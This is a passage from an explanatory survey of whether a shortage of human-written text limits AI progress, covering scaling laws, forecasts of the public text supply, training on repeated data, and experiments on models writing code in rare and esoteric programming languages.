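People who save effort on easy problems might spend it on harder ones and share what they find. Kallel and El Louadi say that proving this happens systematically would refute the collapse mechanism. They cite workplace studies in which support agents and writers worked faster with AI, but those studies measured private output, not contributions to public knowledge. There is little sign of such a shift on Stack Overflow, where even advanced questions have become much rarer, but people may publish their harder work elsewhere, in papers or open-source code.

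Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, in which case falling post counts exaggerate how much people have stopped thinking. In the model, the move would still do harm, because private groups pool less knowledge. Halving n in the illustration, with no AI, lowers the upper steady state from 2.5 to about 1.7 and raises the tipping point from 0.48 to about 0.73. But a chatbot operator that trains on its users' conversations could gain from the move.

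People might also go back to learning for themselves when copying from AI fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues (2026) of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning but leaves the population no better off, because copied information goes out of date. The paradox remained when the simulations added an AI system to copy from, but disappeared when people could relearn after a failed copy. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, knowledge does not recover this way once the stock of general knowledge is very low, because people who lack general knowledge gain little from studying their own case.

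### Assumptions behind collapse, and the place of AI in the model

Full collapse depends on the assumptions that knowledge ages, that only people can renew it, and that AI advice is of little use to someone without general knowledge. The AI in the model never explains the general subject to its users, although today's chatbots routinely do. Acemoglu and colleagues justify this omission by assuming that textbooks and the internet already spread general knowledge well.

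Effort also has to be very elastic, and nobody has measured its elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect elasticity to differ greatly between fields, since doctors and engineers must train for their licences whatever AI can do. They propose comparing contributions from teams that adopt AI at different times, although this would show only the short-run response. The required elasticity is higher if the public by-product is less sensitive to effort. For example, it would rise from 4 to 8 if halving effort reduced the by-product by only about 30%.

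Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical, and it models what people know rather than forecasting AI capabilities. In their equations, the accuracy of AI advice, A, stays fixed while human knowledge disappears. The advice loses its value only because people can no longer use it.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) lets AI performance change. In that model, people adopt AI because it helps them individually, AI-made material enters later training data, and the next models lose accuracy and variety. How much they lose depends on how much of this material developers train on. A developer whose new model performs worse can keep using the old one, which limits the loss to what results from the old model becoming outdated as the world changes.

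## Measurements of whether data or compute limits training

Developers can estimate what a shortage of text costs by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then checking how well each one predicts text it has never seen. A scaling law is a formula that summarises the results. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and proposed the form that most later work builds on. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the project:

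L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average of −log p that pre-training reduces. N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A bigger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. Model size doesn't affect the third term, so even an infinitely large model trained on D tokens would have a loss B/D^β above the floor.

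The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early and to rounding in the paper. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

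With these constants, the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70.

### Ten times the compute, with and without more text

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The refitted law gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974, so the model typically gives the true next token a probability of 14%.

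Suppose the developer now gets ten times as much compute. If text is plentiful, the model and its training text can both grow about 3.2-fold, and the loss falls by 0.053. If there is no more text, all the extra compute has to go into a model ten times as large, and the loss falls by 0.045. The shortage costs about 15% of the gain. It costs more with each further increase in compute:

| Compute | Total fall in loss, text free to grow | Total fall in loss, text fixed | Compute that would do as well as the fixed-text case if text were free to grow |
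|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.053 | 0.045 | 6.7 times |
| 100 times | 0.088 | 0.065 | 20 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.111 | 0.074 | 36 times |

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. At that pace, the developer without new text reaches the three levels in the table about three months, one year and two years late. The formula implies that the delay keeps growing and that some levels are never reached, because with text fixed the loss cannot fall below 1.892, however large the model. A developer who could keep adding text would pass that point after increasing compute about 60-fold.

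The formula assumes, however, that the model sees each token once and that training methods stay the same. A developer who is short of text could do better than the formula predicts by repeating text or improving training methods. But the lower rows of the table probably understate the effect of a text shortage. With 100 times the compute and fixed text, the model has only 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with fewer than 0.4 because the losses in those runs were much higher than the formula predicts.

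The estimated loss from the shortage also depends heavily on the fit. With the original constants, the first tenfold increase loses 31% of its gain when text is fixed, twice as much as with the corrected constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and concluded that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can significantly change the papers' conclusions. The broader advice to grow models and text together seems more reliable, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and still confirms that advice.

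The form of the equation is also open to doubt. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that couples model size and the amount of training text instead of adding a separate term for each. In one test on a restricted set of training runs, its errors on the most distant predictions were about a sixth as large as the Chinchilla law's. With the full set of runs, the two laws predicted about equally badly at that distance.

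### How much public text there is

The developer in the example has no new text by assumption. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when real developers would run out of new text. They estimated that the pages in Google's index hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assumed that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on it several times could be equivalent to having up to five times as much. This gave them an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

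The largest training sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would be using the full stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained on much more text than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, as many do to get small models that are cheap to run. Private messages and closed social networks would delay it by only about a year and a half, even if developers could use all of them.

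O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, reports that this forecast revised one from 2022, which had expected high-quality text to run out in 2026. Developers had since found better ways to use their data, such as training on it repeatedly. They had also learned to filter ordinary web pages so well that the result could be better training data than hand-picked collections, which greatly enlarged the stock of usable text. The estimate depends on how well developers can use low-quality text as well as on how much text people have written, and it may well change again.

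The forecast window has opened, and there is no public sign that any developer has used all the available text. Epoch AI puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of words. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run that used all the text to need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run on Epoch AI's public list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a hundredth of that, though newer models may have used more. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would reach the forecast level in the first half of 2028, very near the original forecast's median date. This is a rough check, because training compute now includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, which uses little web text.

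If compute grows fivefold a year, training needs about 2.2 times as much text each year under the Chinchilla law, but text on the web grows by only about 3% a year. Text in some fields will run short much sooner than text overall. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as acutely scarce. Villalobos and colleagues forecast only a single total and left the search for gaps in particular skills to later work.

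### Training on the same text again

A developer with no new text can train on the old text several times. To find out how much this helps, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens.

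They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5U. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16U. Since the first tenfold increase in compute requires only 3.2 times as much text, repetition could make up nearly all of the difference.

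The formula turned out to be too optimistic at high numbers of passes, because it cannot represent a model that gets worse. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with measured results on fresh text at each model size. They defined the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

where D is the total number of tokens the model reads and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. If a model reads a billion tokens twice and η is 0.9, it does as well as one that read 1.9 billion different tokens. The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to a half after four or five passes at ordinary ratios of text to parameters, and after about ten when there was far more text per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a single-pass run on the same text to compare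 with ended up worse than it.

Chai and Xiong also calculated how best to spend compute when the amount of unique text is fixed. With 500 million tokens, the loss was lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. Beyond that point, any way of spending more compute made the model worse. Larger models reached their limit after fewer passes over a fixed body of text, about 4 at 2 billion parameters compared with about 15 at 127 million. A strict data bottleneck would look like this, although the models were small and Chai and Xiong deliberately kept the training recipe the same.

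A different training recipe can get considerably more out of the same data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorised its training text at the expense of predicting new text. They discouraged memorising by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's weights towards zero, and the best value was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as models grew, though by smaller and smaller amounts, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

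Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered that limit to 3.27, and also making the models larger lowered it further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match this combination, however much compute it had. A single model of 300 million parameters that learned from a group of eight kept 83% of the improvement, so users would not have to run many models at once.

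If the fivefold saving held at the scale of the largest models, it would cover about two years of growth in the demand for text. The researchers' extrapolation suggests it would hold, but it starts from 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the effective stock of public text. The saving also happens only once unless researchers keep finding more like it, and each training recipe still has a limit that depends on the text.

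Their test on mathematics is closer to training on a small specialist archive. They took a model that had finished general pre-training and trained it further on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the ordinary procedure did with the full 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. Training a model in a field with little writing may therefore take much less text than the general scaling law suggests, if that text covers what matters.

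### Better text as a hidden source of progress

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, which forecasters usually call algorithmic progress. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this gain came from better training data rather than better model designs. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese open model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having an almost identical design. Its developers trained it on more text, and on text much closer to the tasks used to test models. Beren admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

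*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined each of seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with each of seven public text collections from the same years. The resulting models were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while the 2025 model recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

The gains behind those two figures evidently overlap, so the figures don't cleanly separate the two contributions. Multiplied together they give 44, but the experiment's own figure for changing both at once, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 60,000 times less than Chinchilla. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so careful filtering may help them more than it would help a large one. Many of the improvements in model design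 also mattered mainly because they let developers train larger models, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot measure.

More importantly for missing knowledge, most of the newer collections improved data quality by discarding pages from the same Common Crawl archive. The 12-fold gain shows how much developers got out of existing text, but it is very weak evidence about the value of text that nobody has written yet. The gains from filtering will also run out eventually, since a developer can only discard so much.

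A rival explanation of the efficiency gains requires hardly any improvement in data. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels. Most of the rest came from training on more text per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both changes help more as compute grows, so developers would have seen efficiency rise just by training bigger models. But the second change only helped developers who had enough text. The measurements stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates them to 10²³.

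The total improvement that these explanations must account for is very uncertain. To estimate it, researchers pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, or they fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Few developers publish their compute, so a handful of models can dominate the estimate. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies a 240-million-fold improvement per year.

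The newsletter's own best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. It treats both better data and the effects of scale as important and does not try to divide the total between them. That seems right on this evidence, because data quality was probably a large source of progress, but nobody can yet reliably say what percentage it contributed.

### The capability record

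The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown in AI progress. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. An earlier Epoch estimate, with data to the end of 2025, was about 15 points a year. Over the same years, activity on public question-and-answer sites fell and the web's stock of text barely grew. This suggests that AI progress does not depend closely on the supply of new text.

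This is good evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck claim, in which progress stops once people stop adding text. It is weaker evidence against the claim that text is running short, because developers still had unused text and could keep enlarging training sets long after the web stopped growing. After 2024, developers also found another way to improve models, through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year.

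A shortage of text for pre-training could explain that lower figure. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) discussed reports that larger pre-training runs had disappointed their developers, who mostly blamed a lack of good text. The public evidence was just as consistent with more text of decent quality adding little. Developers may also have put less effort into non-reasoning models once reasoning models were improving faster.

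The index cannot show that missing data caused no delay, because there is no record of how fast AI would have improved with that data. In an invented example, better records of human work would have raised the rate from 14 points a year to 17. AI systems with those records would have gained 34 points in two years, and systems without them would have needed about two years and five months. A gain that took four years with the records would have taken about ten months longer without them. The delay would keep growing, but the published trend would still be a straight line.

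Higher spending on compute can hide a shortage in the same way. In the worked example, the loss still fell when text was fixed, so a reader who saw only that column would conclude that training was going well. The shortage is visible only in the column for free text.

### Shortages that disappear in an average

A lack of training text on one subject barely changes the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text concerns some industrial process, and a lack of writing about it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, which cuts the probability of each correct token more than sevenfold. The average loss rises by only 0.00002, whereas the first tenfold increase in compute lowered it by 0.053, over 2,000 times as much. In practice the rise could be even smaller, because researchers usually take their test text from the same source as the training text, so a process nobody wrote about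 is missing from both.

In the comparison of yearly text collections, the 2020 collection was The Pile, which drew on 22 sources, including medical papers, program code, court opinions and patents. Models trained on it scored much worse on the ten benchmarks than models trained on the 2019 collection, which contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so knowing patents or case law did little to raise a score. A developer who chose data by the average benchmark score would have discarded the specialist material.

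The supply of text is uneven across languages. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that after filtering, one widely used web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, less than a ten-thousandth of the 1.4 trillion tokens in the worked example. Models can apply some of what they learn from English to other languages, but the total stock of text doesn't measure how well they do so.

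Researchers could look for such gaps by testing one subject at a time, but writing the questions requires someone who knows the subject and can state the correct answers. There is often no benchmark for knowledge that experts have never written down, so a model can lack it without scoring lower on any index.

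## Experiments where little or no human text exists

Programming languages are the easiest place to test for such gaps one subject at a time. Researchers can set the same problem in a language with millions of public projects and in one with a few hundred, then check both answers by running the code. If a model solves the problem in Python but fails in the rarer language, the difficulty lies in the language rather than the algorithm. However, the rarer language may also be harder to program in, so thin documentation may not be the only cause.

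### Two languages newer than the models

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) studies Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose programming languages that had very little public code when companies trained the models in the study. Gleam's first stable version appeared in March 2024 and the MoonBit compiler in December 2024. Before March 2024, the code-sharing site GitHub held only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones.

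The researchers spent about 340 hours preparing three sets of problems. The hardest set has 227 tasks, which they translated into nine languages. Each task gives the model a description and the first line of a function, and an answer counts only if it passes every test. The table shows how often two of the four models solved these tasks in a single attempt.

| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
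|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The four models scored 59% to 89% on Python and Java, 27% to 84% on the five languages in the middle, and 0% to 1% on Gleam and MoonBit.

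Performance doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of code. Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, yet o3-mini still solved more than half of the Racket tasks. Performance collapses somewhere between Racket's amount of code and Gleam's, but the study includes no language in that range, so it doesn't show how much code models need. They apparently need some, but far less than Python has.

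Most of the failures in the new languages were elementary. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and up to 90% of o3-mini's on Gleam, contained syntax errors. In the other languages the share was typically below 10%, although it was about 30% in Java. Many details of a programming language are arbitrary, such as MoonBit's use of the name Array for the equivalent of a Python list. A model can't infer such details from general programming skill. It has to read them or discover them by trial and error, and these models had no compiler.

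Models can sometimes guess their way through a new language when it resembles a familiar one. On the two easier sets of problems, they solved up to 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit tasks, including computing the volume of a cube, for which the MoonBit code looks the same as the Java code. Resemblance also seems to matter among the older languages. Models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, even though Lua had about half as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helped.

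These models are old. GPT-4o and o3-mini learned from text up to October 2023 and Qwen 2.5 Coder from text up to March 2024, while the cutoff for Qwen 3 is unknown. A model trained in 2026 has probably seen much more Gleam, so we can't infer much from the near-zero scores about what current systems can do in the language, but the scores do show how models performed when they had almost no Gleam text to learn from.

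### Adding the missing text

The researchers then tried supplying text about the two languages. Putting similar code examples or passages of documentation into the prompt helped on easy tasks but did little on the hardest set, where the best result was about 2% for Gleam and 12% for MoonBit. They also prepared a short manual covering every feature the tasks required, which is more help than a real user could expect. With it, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 1.8% of the hard Gleam tasks and 6.6% of the hard MoonBit tasks.

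Training on the text worked much better. The researchers gathered code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories, added the official documentation, and continued pre-training two Qwen base models on the result. The Gleam collection held 28.3 million tokens, about a fifty-thousandth of the text used to train Chinchilla, and the MoonBit collection held 13.7 million. After five passes over this material, the models averaged about 15% on the hardest set. Scores rose more on MoonBit than on Gleam, despite half as much text, with the larger model reaching 26% on MoonBit and 12% on Gleam.

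A base model is poor at following instructions, and training it to do so is expensive. Giagnorio and colleagues avoided the expense with some arithmetic on the weights:

W_new = W_language + (W_instruct − W_base).

W_base is the original base model, W_instruct is the developer's released instruction-following version, and W_language is the base model after extra training on Gleam or MoonBit. The difference in brackets roughly captures what instruction training changed, and adding it requires no further training. The average on the hardest set rose to just over 25%, with individual results between 20% and 33%.

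So a few hundred or a few thousand public projects were enough to raise models' performance from almost nothing to near the bottom of the range for the less common languages. This is encouraging for fields with small archives. But people wrote those projects, and the models had already learned a great deal about programming from other people's code.

### Learning from a manual and a compiler

Programmers usually learn a language by looking something up, trying it, reading the error and trying again. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, let models work the same way in Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024. Their agent could search and browse the official documentation, look up individual types, run code, and check a complete solution against public tests. It had up to 15 steps for each problem, and its score came from a separate set of private tests.

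| Model | Cangjie problems solved unaided | With documentation and compiler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 82% |

On a second task, translating Java programs into Cangjie, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max solved nothing unaided and 64% and 72% with the tools.

The models needed both the documentation and the compiler. Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54% when the researchers removed the tools for running and checking code, barely above the 53% it scored by searching the documentation several times and then answering once. Its score also fell to 54% when they removed only the main search tool. The documentation supplies names and rules that a model would be unlikely to guess, and the compiler catches wrong guesses.

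Here a manual replaced the missing forum answers and public code fairly well. The agents also beat a specialised model trained on Cangjie code, which solved 35% of the problems. But that model had only 6.7 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reading works better than training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% unaided, which suggests that it had already seen some Cangjie. The problems were also short, self-contained exercises. A manual may be much less adequate for a large project, where programmers depend on other people's libraries and on knowing which features don't work properly.

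Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on well-organised documentation and informative error messages. Designers of a programming language have good reason to provide both, but few people have a similar reason to write a manual for a trade or a laboratory technique.

### Languages that are strange on purpose

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports the most striking success. It tested six coding agents on four esoteric languages, which are designed to be odd. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a tape of small numbers and change them. Befunge-98 programs are grids in which execution can move in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

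Each agent received a short reference card for the language and worked through 80 problems in a fixed order. The problems were like those in an introductory course, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor. An agent could run code without limit, keep its files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem. An answer had to pass six hidden tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting (xhigh), averaged 99.7% across the four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. The same six agents' published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects, are all within 7 points of one another, so agents that perform similarly at ordinary programming can differ greatly when the language is unfamiliar.

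The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language themselves by writing a program to generate it, which the researchers call metaprogramming. When Opus 4.6 first had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. Brainfuck has no named variables and each cell holds only a number from 0 to 255, so the program has to handle larger numbers digit by digit, and it is easy to lose track of which cell holds what. Opus then wrote a Python program that kept track of the cells and printed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck code, which passed every test. It reused the Python functions on later problems. The instructions had not suggested this method.

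Forbidding it caused a large drop. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. To enforce the ban, the researchers took away the agents' command line, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as automated testing. The choice of familiar language made less difference. With JavaScript in place of Python, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77. With Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79.

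These agents made up for the shortage of Brainfuck code by relying more on their knowledge of a language with a vast archive of code. A model that lacked both Brainfuck code and knowledge of a better-documented language could not do this.

### Advice and working code

The researchers also investigated why the weaker agents did so badly. They condensed the strong agents' methods, mostly those of Opus, into written advice to generate Brainfuck from Python, build reusable parts, test them, and fix the generator when something went wrong. In a second condition, they added some notes and helper code with working functions for tracking cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. The helper code contained no solutions to the 80 problems.

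| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved alone | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

The advice was sound, but the weaker agents could not carry it out. They typically tried to write a generator, then made mistakes in it or patched its output by hand. The helper code handled the part they kept getting wrong. Haiku, however, could not assemble a solution even from working parts. Results were similar in Befunge-98, where GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to 15 with advice and 64 with helper code.

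This matters for tacit knowledge because an obvious remedy is to ask experts to write down how they work. If the difficulty is in the execution, a good description of the method may not be enough, and a model may benefit more from examples of the work itself. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from a few agents on two unusual languages, and the strongest agents needed neither form of help. Those agents had also produced the raw material for the helper code, so one AI system had partly supplied what another lacked.

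### Why the results are hard to compare

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) had earlier tested GPT-5.4 xhigh on the same 80 problems. It gave the model documentation for each language and tried five ways of prompting it, some of which included up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. The model scored between 0% and 11.2%, depending on the language and the prompt. It solved none of the Whitespace problems, but later solved all of them as a coding agent with its own files and unlimited runs.

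Several things changed between the two tests, so we cannot tell which mattered most. The contrast is still a good reason to distrust low scores. Sharma and Chopra had interpreted the small benefit from solved examples as a real limit on what the models could do, but for at least one model, the limit came from the test conditions. Anyone who claims that a capability needs a large archive should check that the model had a fair chance to practise without one.

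The esoteric languages are also an imperfect example of missing text. They have public documentation, interpreters and some public code, and outsiders cannot inspect what the strongest models trained on. Sharma and colleagues say they do not claim that the agents had never seen these languages. The amount of code also does not explain which language is hardest. Brainfuck was the hardest language, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents, even though Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub repositories with a Brainfuck tag and only 11 with a Shakespeare tag.

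Gleam and MoonBit are better examples of ordinary programming languages with little text, but the models in that study were weaker and had only one attempt and no compiler. The Cangjie study used newer models and easier problems. The three sets of scores therefore can't be compared directly, because the studies differ in difficulty, models and tools as well as in the amount of text available.

Good models can already use Python to solve most of the problems in these experiments, so the experiments mainly withheld knowledge of a notation while the models still knew the algorithms. None of the experiments shows what a model could do in a field where people had written nothing about the underlying ideas. Even the agents with compilers had some human documentation. A cleaner experiment would use an invented language, as Sharma and colleagues propose, and vary how much documentation the same agents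 receive, from a full manual to only an interpreter.

### Facts that practice cannot supply

An interpreter can replace text because it contains the rules of its language and will reveal them to anyone who runs enough code. Most facts have no equivalent. Consider the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century official. A model that has never read the date, and has no related clue, has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. In the terms of the scaling laws, its average loss on such dates cannot fall below

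−log(1/365) ≈ 5.9,

however large the model is or however well it reasons.

Research on rare facts usually starts from a 2023 paper by Kandpal and colleagues. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) summarises its finding that a model's accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the person or thing asked about. Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that accuracy in the same research rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, with a very close fit within one family of models.

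When a model's accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of its size, large gains require much larger models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model ten times as large gets 5 percentage points more of the rare facts right. Gaining 20 points would then require a model 10,000 times as large. Writing more about the subject would take fewer resources, but only people who still know the facts could do it.

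The newer papers develop both halves of this result. *Predictable Confabulations* combines model size and topic frequency into a single formula for predicting recall. A larger model can partly make up for fewer mentions, though presumably only if the topic is mentioned at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses the relationship in reverse, estimating a closed model's parameter count from its answers to obscure questions. The method works only if a small model cannot reason its way to answers it lacks the capacity to store.

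*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) is more hopeful about facts that people did record. It distinguishes the facts a model has stored from those it can produce when asked, and finds that leading models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling them. Recall gets harder, for example, when a question's wording differs from the text in which the fact appeared. On this account, some facts that seemed to be missing are already in the weights, and better recall methods could retrieve them without any new text. A delay caused by thin records could therefore end. The finding also makes it harder to estimate a model's size from obscure questions, because two models with the same stored facts might differ in how well they recall them.

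Search reduces the need for repetition further. *Predictable Confabulations* cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects and needed to retrieve documents for the rest. A model with a search tool may need only one accurate page, so the first record of a fact helps far more than the hundredth repetition.

If no record exists, somebody has to make the observation. A laboratory can measure the melting point of a new compound at any time, so the missing record delays a capability by however long the measurement takes. But it may be impossible to find out a birthday that no document preserves, so that answer could be lost permanently.

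A small archive is likely to leave more lasting gaps in a model's knowledge of a human language than of a programming language of similar complexity, because human languages combine arbitrary facts with rules and have no compiler. Muennighoff and colleagues counted roughly 100 million tokens of Basque in a filtered web collection, more than three times as many as the Gleam collection held. But a programmer's agent can detect an error in a line of Gleam within seconds, while a model that writes an unnatural Basque sentence needs a Basque speaker, or good existing text, to correct it.

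### How dependence differs between capabilities

The experiments suggest sorting capabilities by what a model can use in place of the missing text.

| Kind of capability | Example | What can replace a large archive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of particular facts | The birthday of a minor official | One findable record, or a new measurement where that is possible | Strong evidence that recall depends on mentions; reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact |
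| Rule-governed skill with feedback | Writing Cangjie or Brainfuck | A manual, a compiler and repeated attempts | Strong agents recover most or all of their performance on short problems |
| Skill close to a well-documented one | Writing Lua after learning Python | Text about the neighbouring skill | Often good performance, but it is hard to separate resemblance from the text that does exist |
| Judgement without a checkable outcome | Choosing which research project to pursue | Possibly expert assessments, records of past decisions, or judgement learned in other fields | None of these experiments tests it |

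A skill can move between rows when checking becomes easier. Writing correct code is in the second row because a computer can run tests in seconds, and the results can be used as scores for reinforcement learning. The outcome of choosing a research project may take years to arrive, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. A model could make thousands of attempts at a Brainfuck program in the time it takes to get one ambiguous result about a research decision.

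A model may still not need a written record of judgement in every field. Much of a good researcher's judgement may be general, such as noticing that a plan depends on an unlikely assumption, and a model could learn this from fields where people documented their reasoning. But it is hard to know when that judgement fails in a new field. In Brainfuck, Opus found out immediately that its first program was wrong and changed its method. A model that applied the habits of one science to another might get no such feedback.

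Most real work mixes these kinds of capability. Someone maintaining a Mojo program has to write valid syntax, know that a particular release contains a bug, and choose a design that other people will still be able to change in five years. The compiler checks the syntax almost at once. The maintainer could learn about the bug from a single public report, if somebody writes one. It may take the full five years to find out whether other people can still change the design.

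## Experiments that replace human data with reinforcement learning or machine-written text

When an agent works out a rule of Cangjie from a compiler's error messages, it keeps the discovery only for that session or as long as its notes last. Reinforcement learning can make such gains permanent because it updates the model's weights after each batch of checked attempts. Developers can also have a model write the text that people have not written. If either method worked in every field, a shortage of forum answers and textbooks would hardly matter, but experiments with small models have begun to show the limits of both.

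### Sixteen attempts at one problem

In a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a town has 900 people. All of them own candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Of these four things, 437 people own exactly two and 234 own exactly three. Contestants have to work out how many people own all four, and the answer is 73.

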